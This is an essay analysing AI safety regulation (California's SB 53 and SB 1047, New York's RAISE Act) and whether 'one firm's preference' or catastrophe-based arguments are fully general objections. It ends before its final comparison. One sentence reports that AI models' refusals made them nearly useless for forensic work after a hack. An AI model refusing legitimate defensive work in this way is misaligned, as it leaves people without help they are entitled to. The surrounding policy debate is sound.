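Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the bill covered too few companies. They argued that small firms can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Eric Miller's worry about the ten-person startup, however, is a reason to go easier on small firms. A legislature cannot satisfy both concerns, and California sided with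 the smaller firms.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

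The amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for each repeat. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

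If the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes one actor's way of doing things, that actor is most likely the state of California. The act repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers already publish frameworks, and it lists the same ten subjects for a framework to cover.

A company that complies with SB 53 already meets most of New York's requirements, but it must also report critical incidents within 72 hours and describe its framework "in detail". A large developer must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Paying for one's own regulator is hardly a voluntary industry practice, so these additions can't be restated as one actor's preference.

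The compromise also shows how easy it is to make the trivial restatement that a rule is one actor's preference. The sponsors wanted more than they got, and the industry had pressed for less than the original bill. A critic could still call the result Hochul's preference, or California's, or Anthropic's, and no fact about the negotiations would rule out all three.

### SB 1047, which most of the big companies opposed

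SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a useful test because it would have bound the leading companies much more tightly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly committee describes its main requirements:

- Before training a model, a developer would need cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
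- Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or enable such harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance and set auditing standards.
- Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense.

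OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave the amended version guarded support, but a year later it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. If safety bills simply wrote the leading companies' habits into law, these companies should have welcomed this one. Their opposition doesn't show that the bill was good, since companies also oppose bad rules. Newsom said he vetoed it because it could give the public a false sense of security by ignoring smaller models, and because its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

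A critic who blames Anthropic for AI safety regulation can still say that SB 1047 was the preference of its author, Senator Scott Wiener, or of the AI safety movement. This is true, but it changes the actor. If the critic chooses the actor according to who supports each bill, the claim is again the trivial one that every bill is the preference of someone who supports it. Naming the actor before reading the bill would prevent this.

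### Testing and halting

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but does not require them to use any. Mandatory testing would go further. Amodei's June 2026 proposal has two elements that need separate answers, and the first is access for outside evaluators. Anthropic already gives a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. A law requiring the same of every frontier developer would copy Anthropic's practice, and any competitor without such an arrangement would have to adopt one.

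The second element is the government's power to block a model that fails. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives nobody that power, so Anthropic would have to submit to it along with its competitors. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed independent tests in July 2026, though the large developers later disagreed about the Massachusetts proposal. The restatement would be much stronger if a law required every model to pass Anthropic's own tests.

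A halt would not copy any frontier developer's practice, since all of them are building more capable models. It also differs from what Amodei and the signatories of the July statement asked for, which was to slow development or to prepare the means of slowing it. But a rule whose substance can't be restated as one actor's preference can still favor particular firms. A halt that stopped only the leading companies would let others catch up, while one that stopped every company at its present level would preserve the leaders' advantage.

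### Method, result or plan

The answer depends largely on the type of rule. A food-safety law can require a restaurant to cook chicken to a set temperature. It can instead limit the bacteria in the finished meal and let the restaurant decide how to cook it. Or it can require the restaurant to identify where its food might become unsafe, then write and follow a plan to prevent this.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. They say the management-based type directs organizations to plan toward public goals but leaves them flexibility in how to reach them. Their case studies come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

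A rule that prescribes a method is the easiest kind to copy from one firm. If a statute required every developer to run the tests that Anthropic runs, Anthropic would carry on as before, while its competitors would have to switch even if their own tests were better. SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability was a rule of this type, though developers could presumably have met it in more than one way.

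A rule that requires a result leaves the method open, but lawmakers can still set the required result at a level that one firm already meets. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is a rule of this kind. A requirement to pass a test before release is too, at least in form, but in practice somebody must choose the test, and developers will adapt their methods to it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly management-based. They adopt the practice of writing a safety plan without adopting any particular company's plan. A drawback of such rules, according to Coglianese and Lazer, is ambiguity over what counts as "good management". A regulator deciding whether a plan is good enough may well compare it with the plans of the most prominent companies, so one firm's approach could become the standard without any legislator voting for it.

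California largely avoids this problem by not grading the plans. But a law that avoids imposing one firm's practice may also require less of every firm. In California, a developer can write an undemanding framework, follow it faithfully and stay within the law. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for two changes: more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and a power for regulators to update the rules. These would make weak plans easier to spot or correct, but they would also give Anthropic's standards more opportunity to spread.

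### Is having no rule also somebody's way?

A regime with no AI-specific rules seems to impose nobody's preference, because it requires no developer to change. Treating it as a neutral starting point makes a safety rule look like an imposition while the existing arrangement does not. Few officials propose such a bare regime, however. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the White House order challenging state AI laws still supported a "minimally burdensome" federal one.

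The legal scholar Robert Hale attacked that idea a century ago in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a reply to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver thought government should enforce contracts and prevent violence and fraud, but have few powers to direct industry. He believed that when government protects property, it only stops people from using force against owners. Hale answered that the law forbids outsiders to use an owner's property even peacefully. The owner can lift this prohibition in return for something, such as five cents for a bag of peanuts or a day's work in a factory.

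A worker with no money may not eat food or farm land without the owner's consent. Hale concluded that the law of property pushes the worker into taking a job. Workers and customers can also put pressure on owners by withholding their labor and money. If the law moved control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union, it would "neither add to nor subtract from the constraint" that government supports, but only give the constraining power to different people. Hale stressed that calling something coercive did not mean condemning it.

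His argument can be extended to AI. Where no AI-specific rule exists, property law still lets a developer decide when to release a model and prevents worried neighbors from entering the data center and turning the machines off. If the model harms them, they may be able to sue afterward. This arrangement suits developers who want to move quickly and customers who want new products, but leaves other people to bear part of the risk. The trivial restatement therefore also applies to having no AI-specific rule, because someone prefers that arrangement and everyone has to live with it.

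Libertarians reply that threatening people is different from leaving them alone. *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (Cato Unbound, 2007) reports a survey of economists who had signed a statement in favor of raising the minimum wage. Of the 95 who answered, more than half said that a minimum wage law is not coercive in any significant sense. The essay objects that such a law threatens physical aggression against employers who pay less. An essay from the Mises Institute likewise argues that "coercion" should refer only to physical violence, not to nonviolent pressure such as a spouse's nagging. On this view, a fine for failing to publish a safety framework threatens force against a company that has attacked nobody, whereas the absence of the fine threatens no one.

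Hale's sense of coercion is very broad. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post on a libertarian blog, points out that the same reasoning applies to rights over one's own body, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. Hale could accept this, since he used the word without moral judgment. But if every legal arrangement is coercive in his sense, coercion cannot be a reason to prefer either having a safety rule or having none.

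The libertarian reply has a difficulty, because the law also uses force against trespassers who have attacked nobody. A libertarian who calls that force defense but calls the safety fine aggression needs an account of what people are entitled to, including whether a developer is entitled to expose others to danger. A libertarian who counts recklessly endangering others as aggression might support a ban on releasing a model likely to help someone build a biological weapon, but oppose a duty to publish a framework, because a company that merely fails to publish has not endangered anyone. Neither judgment would depend on which company wanted the rule.

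## Does an objection that fits every rule count against any of them?

Anyone can restate any proposal as something its sponsor wants, so being able to do so is not evidence that a particular proposal is self-serving. This holds even though some proposals really are self-serving and the restatement is true of those too. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, an observation that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

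The rule compares how likely an observation would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. In terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 40% chance that a bill mainly serves its sponsor. Out of 100 such bills, 40 would mainly serve their sponsors. A critic can restate all 100 as the sponsor's preference, so hearing the restatement rules out none of them, and the chance is still 40%.

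The lawmaker then reads the bill and finds an exemption for the sponsor's own products. If 60% of self-serving bills contain such an exemption and 10% of the others do, then 24 of the 40 self-serving bills have one, and so do 6 of the other 60. Since 24 of the 30 bills with an exemption are self-serving, the probability that this bill is self-serving rises to 80%. If the lawmaker had found no exemption, the probability would have fallen to about 23%, because only 16 of the 70 bills without one are self-serving. Reading the bill was worthwhile because it could have moved the estimate in either direction.

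Real lawmakers would dispute both percentages, but they would at least be disputing how often honest sponsors write such exemptions, which they could investigate.

An objection that fits every bill can still be evidence when a well-informed critic chooses which bills to raise it against. Suppose the critic raises it against 36 of the 40 self-serving bills and only 18 of the other 60. A lawmaker who hears it from that critic should raise the estimated chance that the bill is self-serving to two-thirds. The critic's reasons for choosing that bill would be better evidence than the choice itself, so the critic might as well state them. If the critic objects only to bills he dislikes, as Yudkowsky worried people would do with fully general counterarguments, his choice reveals little beyond his tastes.

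The more substantive claim, that a rule copies one firm's practice, is false of many bills, so it could be evidence against a rule when it is true. How strong that evidence is depends on how often good rules also copy a firm's practice. They may do so quite often, because lawmakers know that a practice some firm already follows is workable.

### Arguments and testimony

Critics who dismiss a proposal because of who made it may be committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its source. Suppose the head of an AI company argues that the law should require tests for some danger because competition discourages companies from testing voluntarily. Even if he owns a lot of stock, that has no bearing on whether competition has this effect or whether a legal duty would counteract it, and anyone can examine both claims without trusting him.

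In June 2024 Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that Congress should stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to the author's note to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining OpenAI to build a team that would shape its frontier AI policy. Their new jobs don't change what their 2024 article got right or wrong.

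A source's interest matters much more when the source is reporting facts that nobody else can check. Suppose a company announces that an unreleased model can help people build biological weapons, and only its own staff have tested the model. Say it would make this announcement 90% of the time if the danger were real. A disinterested laboratory might raise a false alarm 10% of the time, while a company that hoped for strict rules might do so 45% of the time. The laboratory's report multiplies the odds of real danger by nine and the company's report only doubles them. The lawmaker should still take the company's report as evidence, but as weaker evidence, and should ask for outsiders to test the model. (A company may also have a commercial reason to *hide* such a danger, which would make a warning more credible.)

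Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, took roughly this approach to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), he warned that Amodei has "significant skin in the game" that may alter his policy analysis, and advised lawmakers to listen with healthy skepticism. He then went through Amodei's principles one at a time and agreed with most of them. But he noted that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare small firms, and he wanted lawmakers to look at what AI companies actually experience.

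### Salib's case against the critics of RAISE and SB 1047

The best-documented dispute over objections that fit any AI safety rule took place in June 2025. New York's legislature had passed the original, stricter RAISE Act, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) asked why writers who believed AI could cause mass casualties and wanted targeted rules to prevent this kept opposing such rules when legislators wrote them. He named Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein, whom he admired, and described himself as skeptical of AI regulation in general.

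Two weeks earlier, Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, had criticized the New York bill. Salib picked out four objections:

1. **Penalties.** A $10 million fine could be a routine business cost for a large lab but threaten the existence of a small one.
2. **Enforcement.** The state attorney general had too few staff with technical expertise, and might go after the smallest labs because the large ones have top lawyers.
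3. **Vague terms.** The bill required "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately" reduce risk, although researchers had reached no consensus on what those were. State judges with little training in AI would have to decide first, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes.
4. **Auditors.** The bill called for annual independent audits, but few people were qualified to perform them. If several states passed similar laws and their courts read them differently, a lab might need a separate auditor for each.

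Salib conceded that these criticisms, and similar ones Ball and Rozenshtein had made of California's SB 1047, were not "wrong, exactly". But he complained that they "tip easily into fully general objections" that would apply to any law. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources and may use its discretion badly, and any given fine hurts a startup more than an incumbent. He thought vagueness could even help when nobody yet knew which precautions were best.

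He then compared the two bills with the realistic alternatives. Both bills applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training, few of which are startups. Both let companies choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits, and capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin the firms they covered. SB 1047's sponsors had also narrowed its definition of when a model causes a disaster by excluding cases where the model only repeated information available elsewhere online. Salib thought all three critics would agree that the average AI bill is "horrible", so a bill picked at random from Congress would probably be worse than RAISE.

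Salib thought it made sense to reject RAISE and hold out for federal law only if the critic could both describe a better law and give a reason to expect Congress to pass it. He saw little sign of either. President Trump had rescinded the previous administration's order on AI, and Vice President Vance had derided "hand-wringing about safety". Salib expected the proposed ban to leave the country with no law against AI catastrophes for years.

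"Tip easily into" is rightly more careful than saying that the objections *are* fully general, because three of the four have a specific version as well as a general one. A fixed fine weighs more heavily on a small firm, so Frazier's first objection applies much more to RAISE than to SB 1047, which set its fines as a percentage of the cost of training the model. Regulators are always short of staff, but a law can fund its own enforcement by charging the companies it covers. As for vagueness, a duty to publish a safety plan is much clearer than a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk".

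The fourth objection, that there are too few auditors, applies only to laws that require audits, and most laws don't. Salib's list of things that are true of any law includes nothing about auditors.

The later history of RAISE confirms that Frazier's objections applied more to some laws than to others. The final act dropped the audits and cut the maximum fines. The original bill's stricter requirements would have included a ban on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final version also created an office in the state's financial regulator with power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers share the cost of administering the law. Frazier's third and fourth objections therefore have much less force against the final act, and his second has somewhat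 less. His first now applies differently, since a $1 million fine is less likely to destroy a small lab and even less likely to deter a large one. These changes would not have affected an objection that applied equally to every law.

### The critics' best answer

Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein can therefore reply that the flaws they found vary in degree, and that pointing them out is a way to choose between rules. Their other writing supports this. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" similar federal laws. Their most fundamental objection was that one state's view of the right tradeoff between risk and benefit may not represent the country's, and this objection doesn't apply to a federal law. Salib was wrong to describe the article as a call to preempt all state AI regulation. It aimed mainly at rules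 for developing models, and would have left states free to decide, for example, whether employers may use AI to screen job applicants.

Salib thought Congress could safely wait, and preempt state laws later if bad ones began to spread. In the same article, Ball and Rozenshtein had already answered that this would be too late, because companies commit capital to AI years in advance and a poor early rule could send the industry in the wrong direction. They gave no example of a state rule misdirecting AI investment, and in 2024 few state rules could have done so.

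Ball has been especially careful to separate general objections from specific ones. Critics of SB 1047 often complained that the amount of computing power used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) replied that the law "uses proxies all the time", and objected instead that training compute was a bad one. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it.

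They also proposed a replacement rule that would regulate any company spending more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever models it builds. This is a good model for criticizing a safety rule because they identified a defect that other rules lack, gave a case in which it would have mattered, and proposed an alternative.

In October 2025 Ball went further and drafted a federal statute, which he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as *Be It Enacted*. It would require the biggest spenders on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, a duty he based on California's SB 53. Companies with widely used language models would also have to publish how they intend those models to behave. In exchange, states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. The draft met Salib's demand, made four months earlier, that critics describe a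 better law.

Salib's argument is strongest against what the critics supported in June 2025. He says all three favored a ban on state AI laws, and the ban before Congress came with no federal safety rules. Their objections may have been reasons to prefer other rules to RAISE, but the ban would have produced no rules. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1, 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), so nobody found out how long Congress would have taken to fill the gap.

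Some of Salib's forecasts have held up better than others. He predicted that states would copy one another's safety laws instead of passing incompatible ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that the New York and California laws now have largely identical scope and core requirements, although New York did the copying. He also predicted that if bills like SB 1047 failed, the result would probably be worse law or none. California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53 a year after the veto, and *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, judged the new law "a better first step". Someone who thinks developers should have a legal duty to take reasonable care against disasters would disagree, since SB 1047 contained that duty and SB 53 does not.

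By July 2026 Congress did have a serious safety bill, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good by displacing so many state laws. Like Salib, he compared the bill with the realistic alternative, which by then included California's law and would soon include New York's. A bill that might have been an improvement in 2025 could therefore be a step backward.

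Supporters of regulation also make arguments that would fit any law. When Ball criticized an early draft of SB 1047, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that critics always assume the state will enforce a law exactly as written, and that if it enforced every law that way, everyone would be in jail within a week. This defense would excuse any badly written bill. Ball answered in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that if officials do not follow the text, it matters a great deal who has the discretion. He also pointed out that under the draft's wording, a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe might face a perjury charge, though he doubted that this provision would survive.

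Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE, told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists" (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Read literally, that would justify passing any bill that has the votes. Salib's "bird in the hand" argument comes close, but he gave specific reasons for thinking that RAISE was better than most bills and that nothing better was coming. Both claims could have turned out false, and by 2026 it was at least doubtful that nothing better was coming.

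### When a general reason is a good one

A consideration can apply to every rule and still carry weight. Many people believe that anyone who wants to coerce others must justify doing so. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that, other things being equal, legislators should leave people free to choose. This presumption against coercion applies to AI testing, food codes and speed limits alike. It differs from a fully general objection because a strong enough argument for a rule can overcome it, as the argument for speed limits presumably does.

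A presumption against binding rules sets how confident a lawmaker must be before voting for one. A lawmaker might, for example, need to be 80% sure that a rule would do more good than harm. That standard doesn't make any particular bill more or less likely to be good, or rank one bill above another, but it does mean that more bills fail. In its trivial form, the restatement objection doesn't even give a reason to treat having no rule as the default, because that is also somebody's preference.

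Ball's draft statute shows that someone can hold a presumption against regulation and still find enough evidence to overcome it. He wrote that there was enough evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". He thought the evidence justified mandatory disclosure, but not government instructions on how to reduce the risks, which he expected to cause more problems than they solved. He became willing to accept more as the evidence grew. His June 2026 essay, as described in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, proposed that government-certified private auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, immediately asked who would audit labs instead of working in them. Frazier's fourth objection to RAISE raised the same problem, and it counts equally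 against Ball's plan.

Ball holds his presumption partly because early mistakes are hard to undo. He told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI and other global problems, that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic". Frazier's remedy is to give AI laws sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, and to require the state to collect data on whether the law works. These measures would reduce the harm from a mistake, so lawmakers who adopted them could reasonably accept weaker evidence before acting.

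A presumption becomes a fully general objection if its holder sets the standard so high that nothing could meet it. Frazier's 2026 article comes near this when it asks lawmakers to reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Proof of a catastrophic risk might arrive only with the catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that much of the value of frontier regulation comes from gathering evidence before dangerous properties are obvious, when only the developers can see them. If so, a critic who refuses to require disclosure until the risk is proven is demanding evidence that disclosure was supposed to provide. Frazier could answer that outsiders can learn a lot without compelling anyone. In May 2026 he and Ball proposed that labs voluntarily submit new models to a federal testing center before release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires*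 (2026) suggested that this might also prevent "more onerous, formal requirements". But a voluntary scheme works only for labs that choose to join, and a lab has less reason to join the more it has to hide.

### Hirschman's stock arguments

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied general-purpose arguments against three waves of reform: the civil rights proclaimed in the French Revolution, the extension of the vote, and the welfare state. Opponents kept returning to the same three arguments. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility thesis that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier achievement.

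All three arguments appear in the dispute over AI safety laws. Frazier made the perversity argument when he warned that rules such as RAISE could drive bad actors to other jurisdictions and so do "more harm than good". He made the futility argument when he predicted that labs would produce ever-longer reports as "accountability theatre". Ball and Rozenshtein made the jeopardy argument when they said that state rules would endanger American competitiveness in AI.

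Hirschman found that reformers had stock arguments too. They say that failing to act will bring disaster, that a new reform and the old ones will strengthen each other, and that history is on their side, so resistance is useless. Salib used the first of these arguments when he wrote that four years is "an eternity" in AI. Hirschman thought both sides' reliance on stock arguments made democratic debate harder, because people who reason this way have no need to listen to each other.

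He did not conclude that the stock arguments are always false. Reforms sometimes do backfire, and delay is sometimes disastrous. When people use an argument often, there is reason to suspect they haven't checked whether it fits the case, but only checking can show whether it does. Frazier's perversity argument can be checked, because he predicts that an understaffed attorney general will sue small labs first and that some developers will leave the state. New York's enforcement record could prove him wrong. The bare statement that a law is what Anthropic wanted includes no prediction about the law's effects.

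## Can an appeal to safety justify any regime?

If the predicted disaster is bad enough, the common warning that failing to act will bring it about seems to support not just a disclosure law but also licensing, a worldwide halt, or surveillance of programmers in their homes. Critics object that this argument can be used to justify any regime. Their objection is older than the dispute over AI, and its most careful version comes from environmental law.

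### Precaution on every side

The precautionary principle is that governments should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The strong form requires regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

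The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), but argued that the strong form gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, so the strong principle forbids regulating, doing nothing, and everything in between. A regulator who holds back a new drug until long trials end protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to suffer from the disease. A country that bans nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may burn more coal.

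In AI, safeguards against hackers have already hampered the victim of a hack. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July 2026. According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from five Democrats to the administration, the company had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals made them of little use for forensic work.

Sunstein thought people find guidance in the strong precautionary principle only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who fears losing control of AI will think the principle requires a halt, while someone who fears that China will take the lead will think it forbids one. Sunstein still thought governments could give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome when nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, as long as they also counted the costs and new dangers of doing so.

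### When the stakes swamp the costs

About 8 billion people are alive today. A measure that cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points therefore saves, on average, 80,000 lives:

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000

US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million when weighing a regulation's costs. At that rate, the measure would be worth about $1 trillion, enough to cover a century of an agency that costs the economy $10 billion a year. Counting future people would make the figure far larger. Almost any measure would pass such a test, and nobody could detect whether it had failed to reduce the risk, because no instrument could distinguish a 2% risk from a 1.999% risk.

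An opponent can use the same calculation to argue against regulation. If a licensing law drove research to a less careful country and raised the risk by 0.001 percentage points, it would cause 80,000 expected deaths. High stakes magnify a measure's effect whether it is good or bad, so they are not evidence that the measure would help.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest only on people's judgment. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of earlier impacts, but extinction caused by AI has no such record and no comparable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing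 extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor still favor government action, provided the policies make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Better defenses against cyberattacks would probably qualify, but a halt to frontier development would not. If the experts' 3% estimate is about right, however, policies chosen by this standard may be much too weak.

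### Surveillance and the fear of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument from catastrophe furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly beneficial or mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with only glass, metal and an electric current. In any large population, a few people would want to do it, so cities could survive only if the authorities stopped nearly all of them in advance.

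He then describes what that might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would monitor the recordings, and officers would be ready to intervene.

Bostrom heavily qualified this passage, which critics often cite as showing where concern about safety leads. He argued that if the urn contains a black ball, that is a reason for intensive policing and stronger global governance, though other reasons could outweigh it. He did not claim that the urn does contain one. He also warned that these measures could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone.

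His argument for watching every individual also assumes that anyone could cause the catastrophe at home. If only companies with billions of dollars' worth of chips can build a dangerous model, governments could watch a few dozen data centers instead. So even this argument does not justify just any regime.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, takes the political danger more seriously than the technological one. In 2025 he lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and that June he explained his idea of the Antichrist to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Thiel thinks a modern tyrant would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it, under the slogan "peace and safety". The phrase comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which people say it just before sudden destruction.

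Governments have used emergencies to gain power, and they do not always give it back. But an honest official facing a real danger would also warn people about it, so we can't identify a tyrant by the warnings alone. Thiel's own warning uses the kind of argument he distrusts, since he invokes a catastrophe, world tyranny, to argue for a policy. Douthat suggested to him that such a ruler might well use the surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in.

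### "We have to try"

These fears came up together in a debate on the forum LessWrong in April 2024. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Tabarrok (2024) argued that believing AI poses an existential risk is no reason to want governments in charge of it. He argued that officials gain little from preventing harm outside their borders or after their terms end, but a lot from better weapons. He wrote that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, and the result was large arsenals and a stagnant nuclear power industry. He also cited the US environmental movement, whose legal victories in the 1970s now obstruct solar and wind farms.

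Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that advocates of regulation knew it often misfires. Their core argument was that "we have to try", because a world that did not regulate the most powerful AI was even more likely to be doomed.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to any argument that a terrible measure is worth trying because the alternative is doom. He borrowed a point from another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. Their best hope is that they are wrong, in which case drastic measures could do great harm. Ngo worried that the rules the most pessimistic people wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either by enabling totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI systems behave as intended.

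Kokotajlo answered that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. He added that Ngo's objection would also rule out surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. This is a fair reply to a ban on all risky remedies, but surgeons choose a particular operation and usually know how earlier patients fared. "We have to try" does not identify which policy to try. Another commenter, Seth Herd, reported that many LessWrong readers thought the situation so desperate that "merely rolling the dice to change anything would make sense", though he did not agree with them. Their argument uses safety to justify almost any policy, since a change chosen at random could just as well be the abolition of every safety team.

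Kokotajlo himself was more selective, and said that if he had a megaphone he would not use it to call for more AI regulation in general. His minimal proposal was that developers should publicly report what their internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave as intended. His maximal proposal was a single United Nations project in which member nations would vote on each major training run. He would also have welcomed a pause, which he thought would be harder for companies to capture than a more complicated rule, but he did not expect one to happen. The same fear of AI motivated all three ideas, and he chose among them by how politically feasible and how easily corrupted they were.

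Tabarrok's side of the debate also had trouble with overreach. A commenter asked why anyone would entrust human survival to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms take the future into account better than governments do. He argued that a retiring farmer will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such incentive. The commenter said this proved too much, because democracy would be pointless if elected officials followed only their own interests. The farmer's incentive also depends on there being a future buyer, and human extinction would leave none.

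The most useful exchange was about the deaths a delay could cause. Matthew Barnett noted that before the pandemic about 0.7% of people died each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of up to 0.7% of the population, or about 56 million people. For people alive today, the pause would therefore be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for anyone concerned mainly with present people, but guessed that a pause at the right moment would cut the risk by at least ten percentage points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much above 10%, doubted that any measure could reduce it by that much.

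By this standard, a year's pause that cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points would fall short by a factor of 700. The 80,000 expected lives it saved could outweigh almost any sum of money, but not 56 million lives. Barnett's figure is speculative, because it assumes that AI would soon end ordinary death. Still, the two men were arguing about how much good and harm a pause would do, and either could have lost the argument.

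### What a safety argument has to compare

Incompatible regimes cannot all be best, so an advocate of one has to show that it is better than the others. This means comparing how much each would reduce the risk, what burdens it would impose, and how likely it would be to backfire.

Suppose that a licensing law has a 70% chance of cutting extinction risk by 0.010 percentage points. It also has a 30% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by 0.020 points, perhaps by driving research abroad. A disclosure law has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 0.003 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.001, perhaps by giving attackers useful information. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

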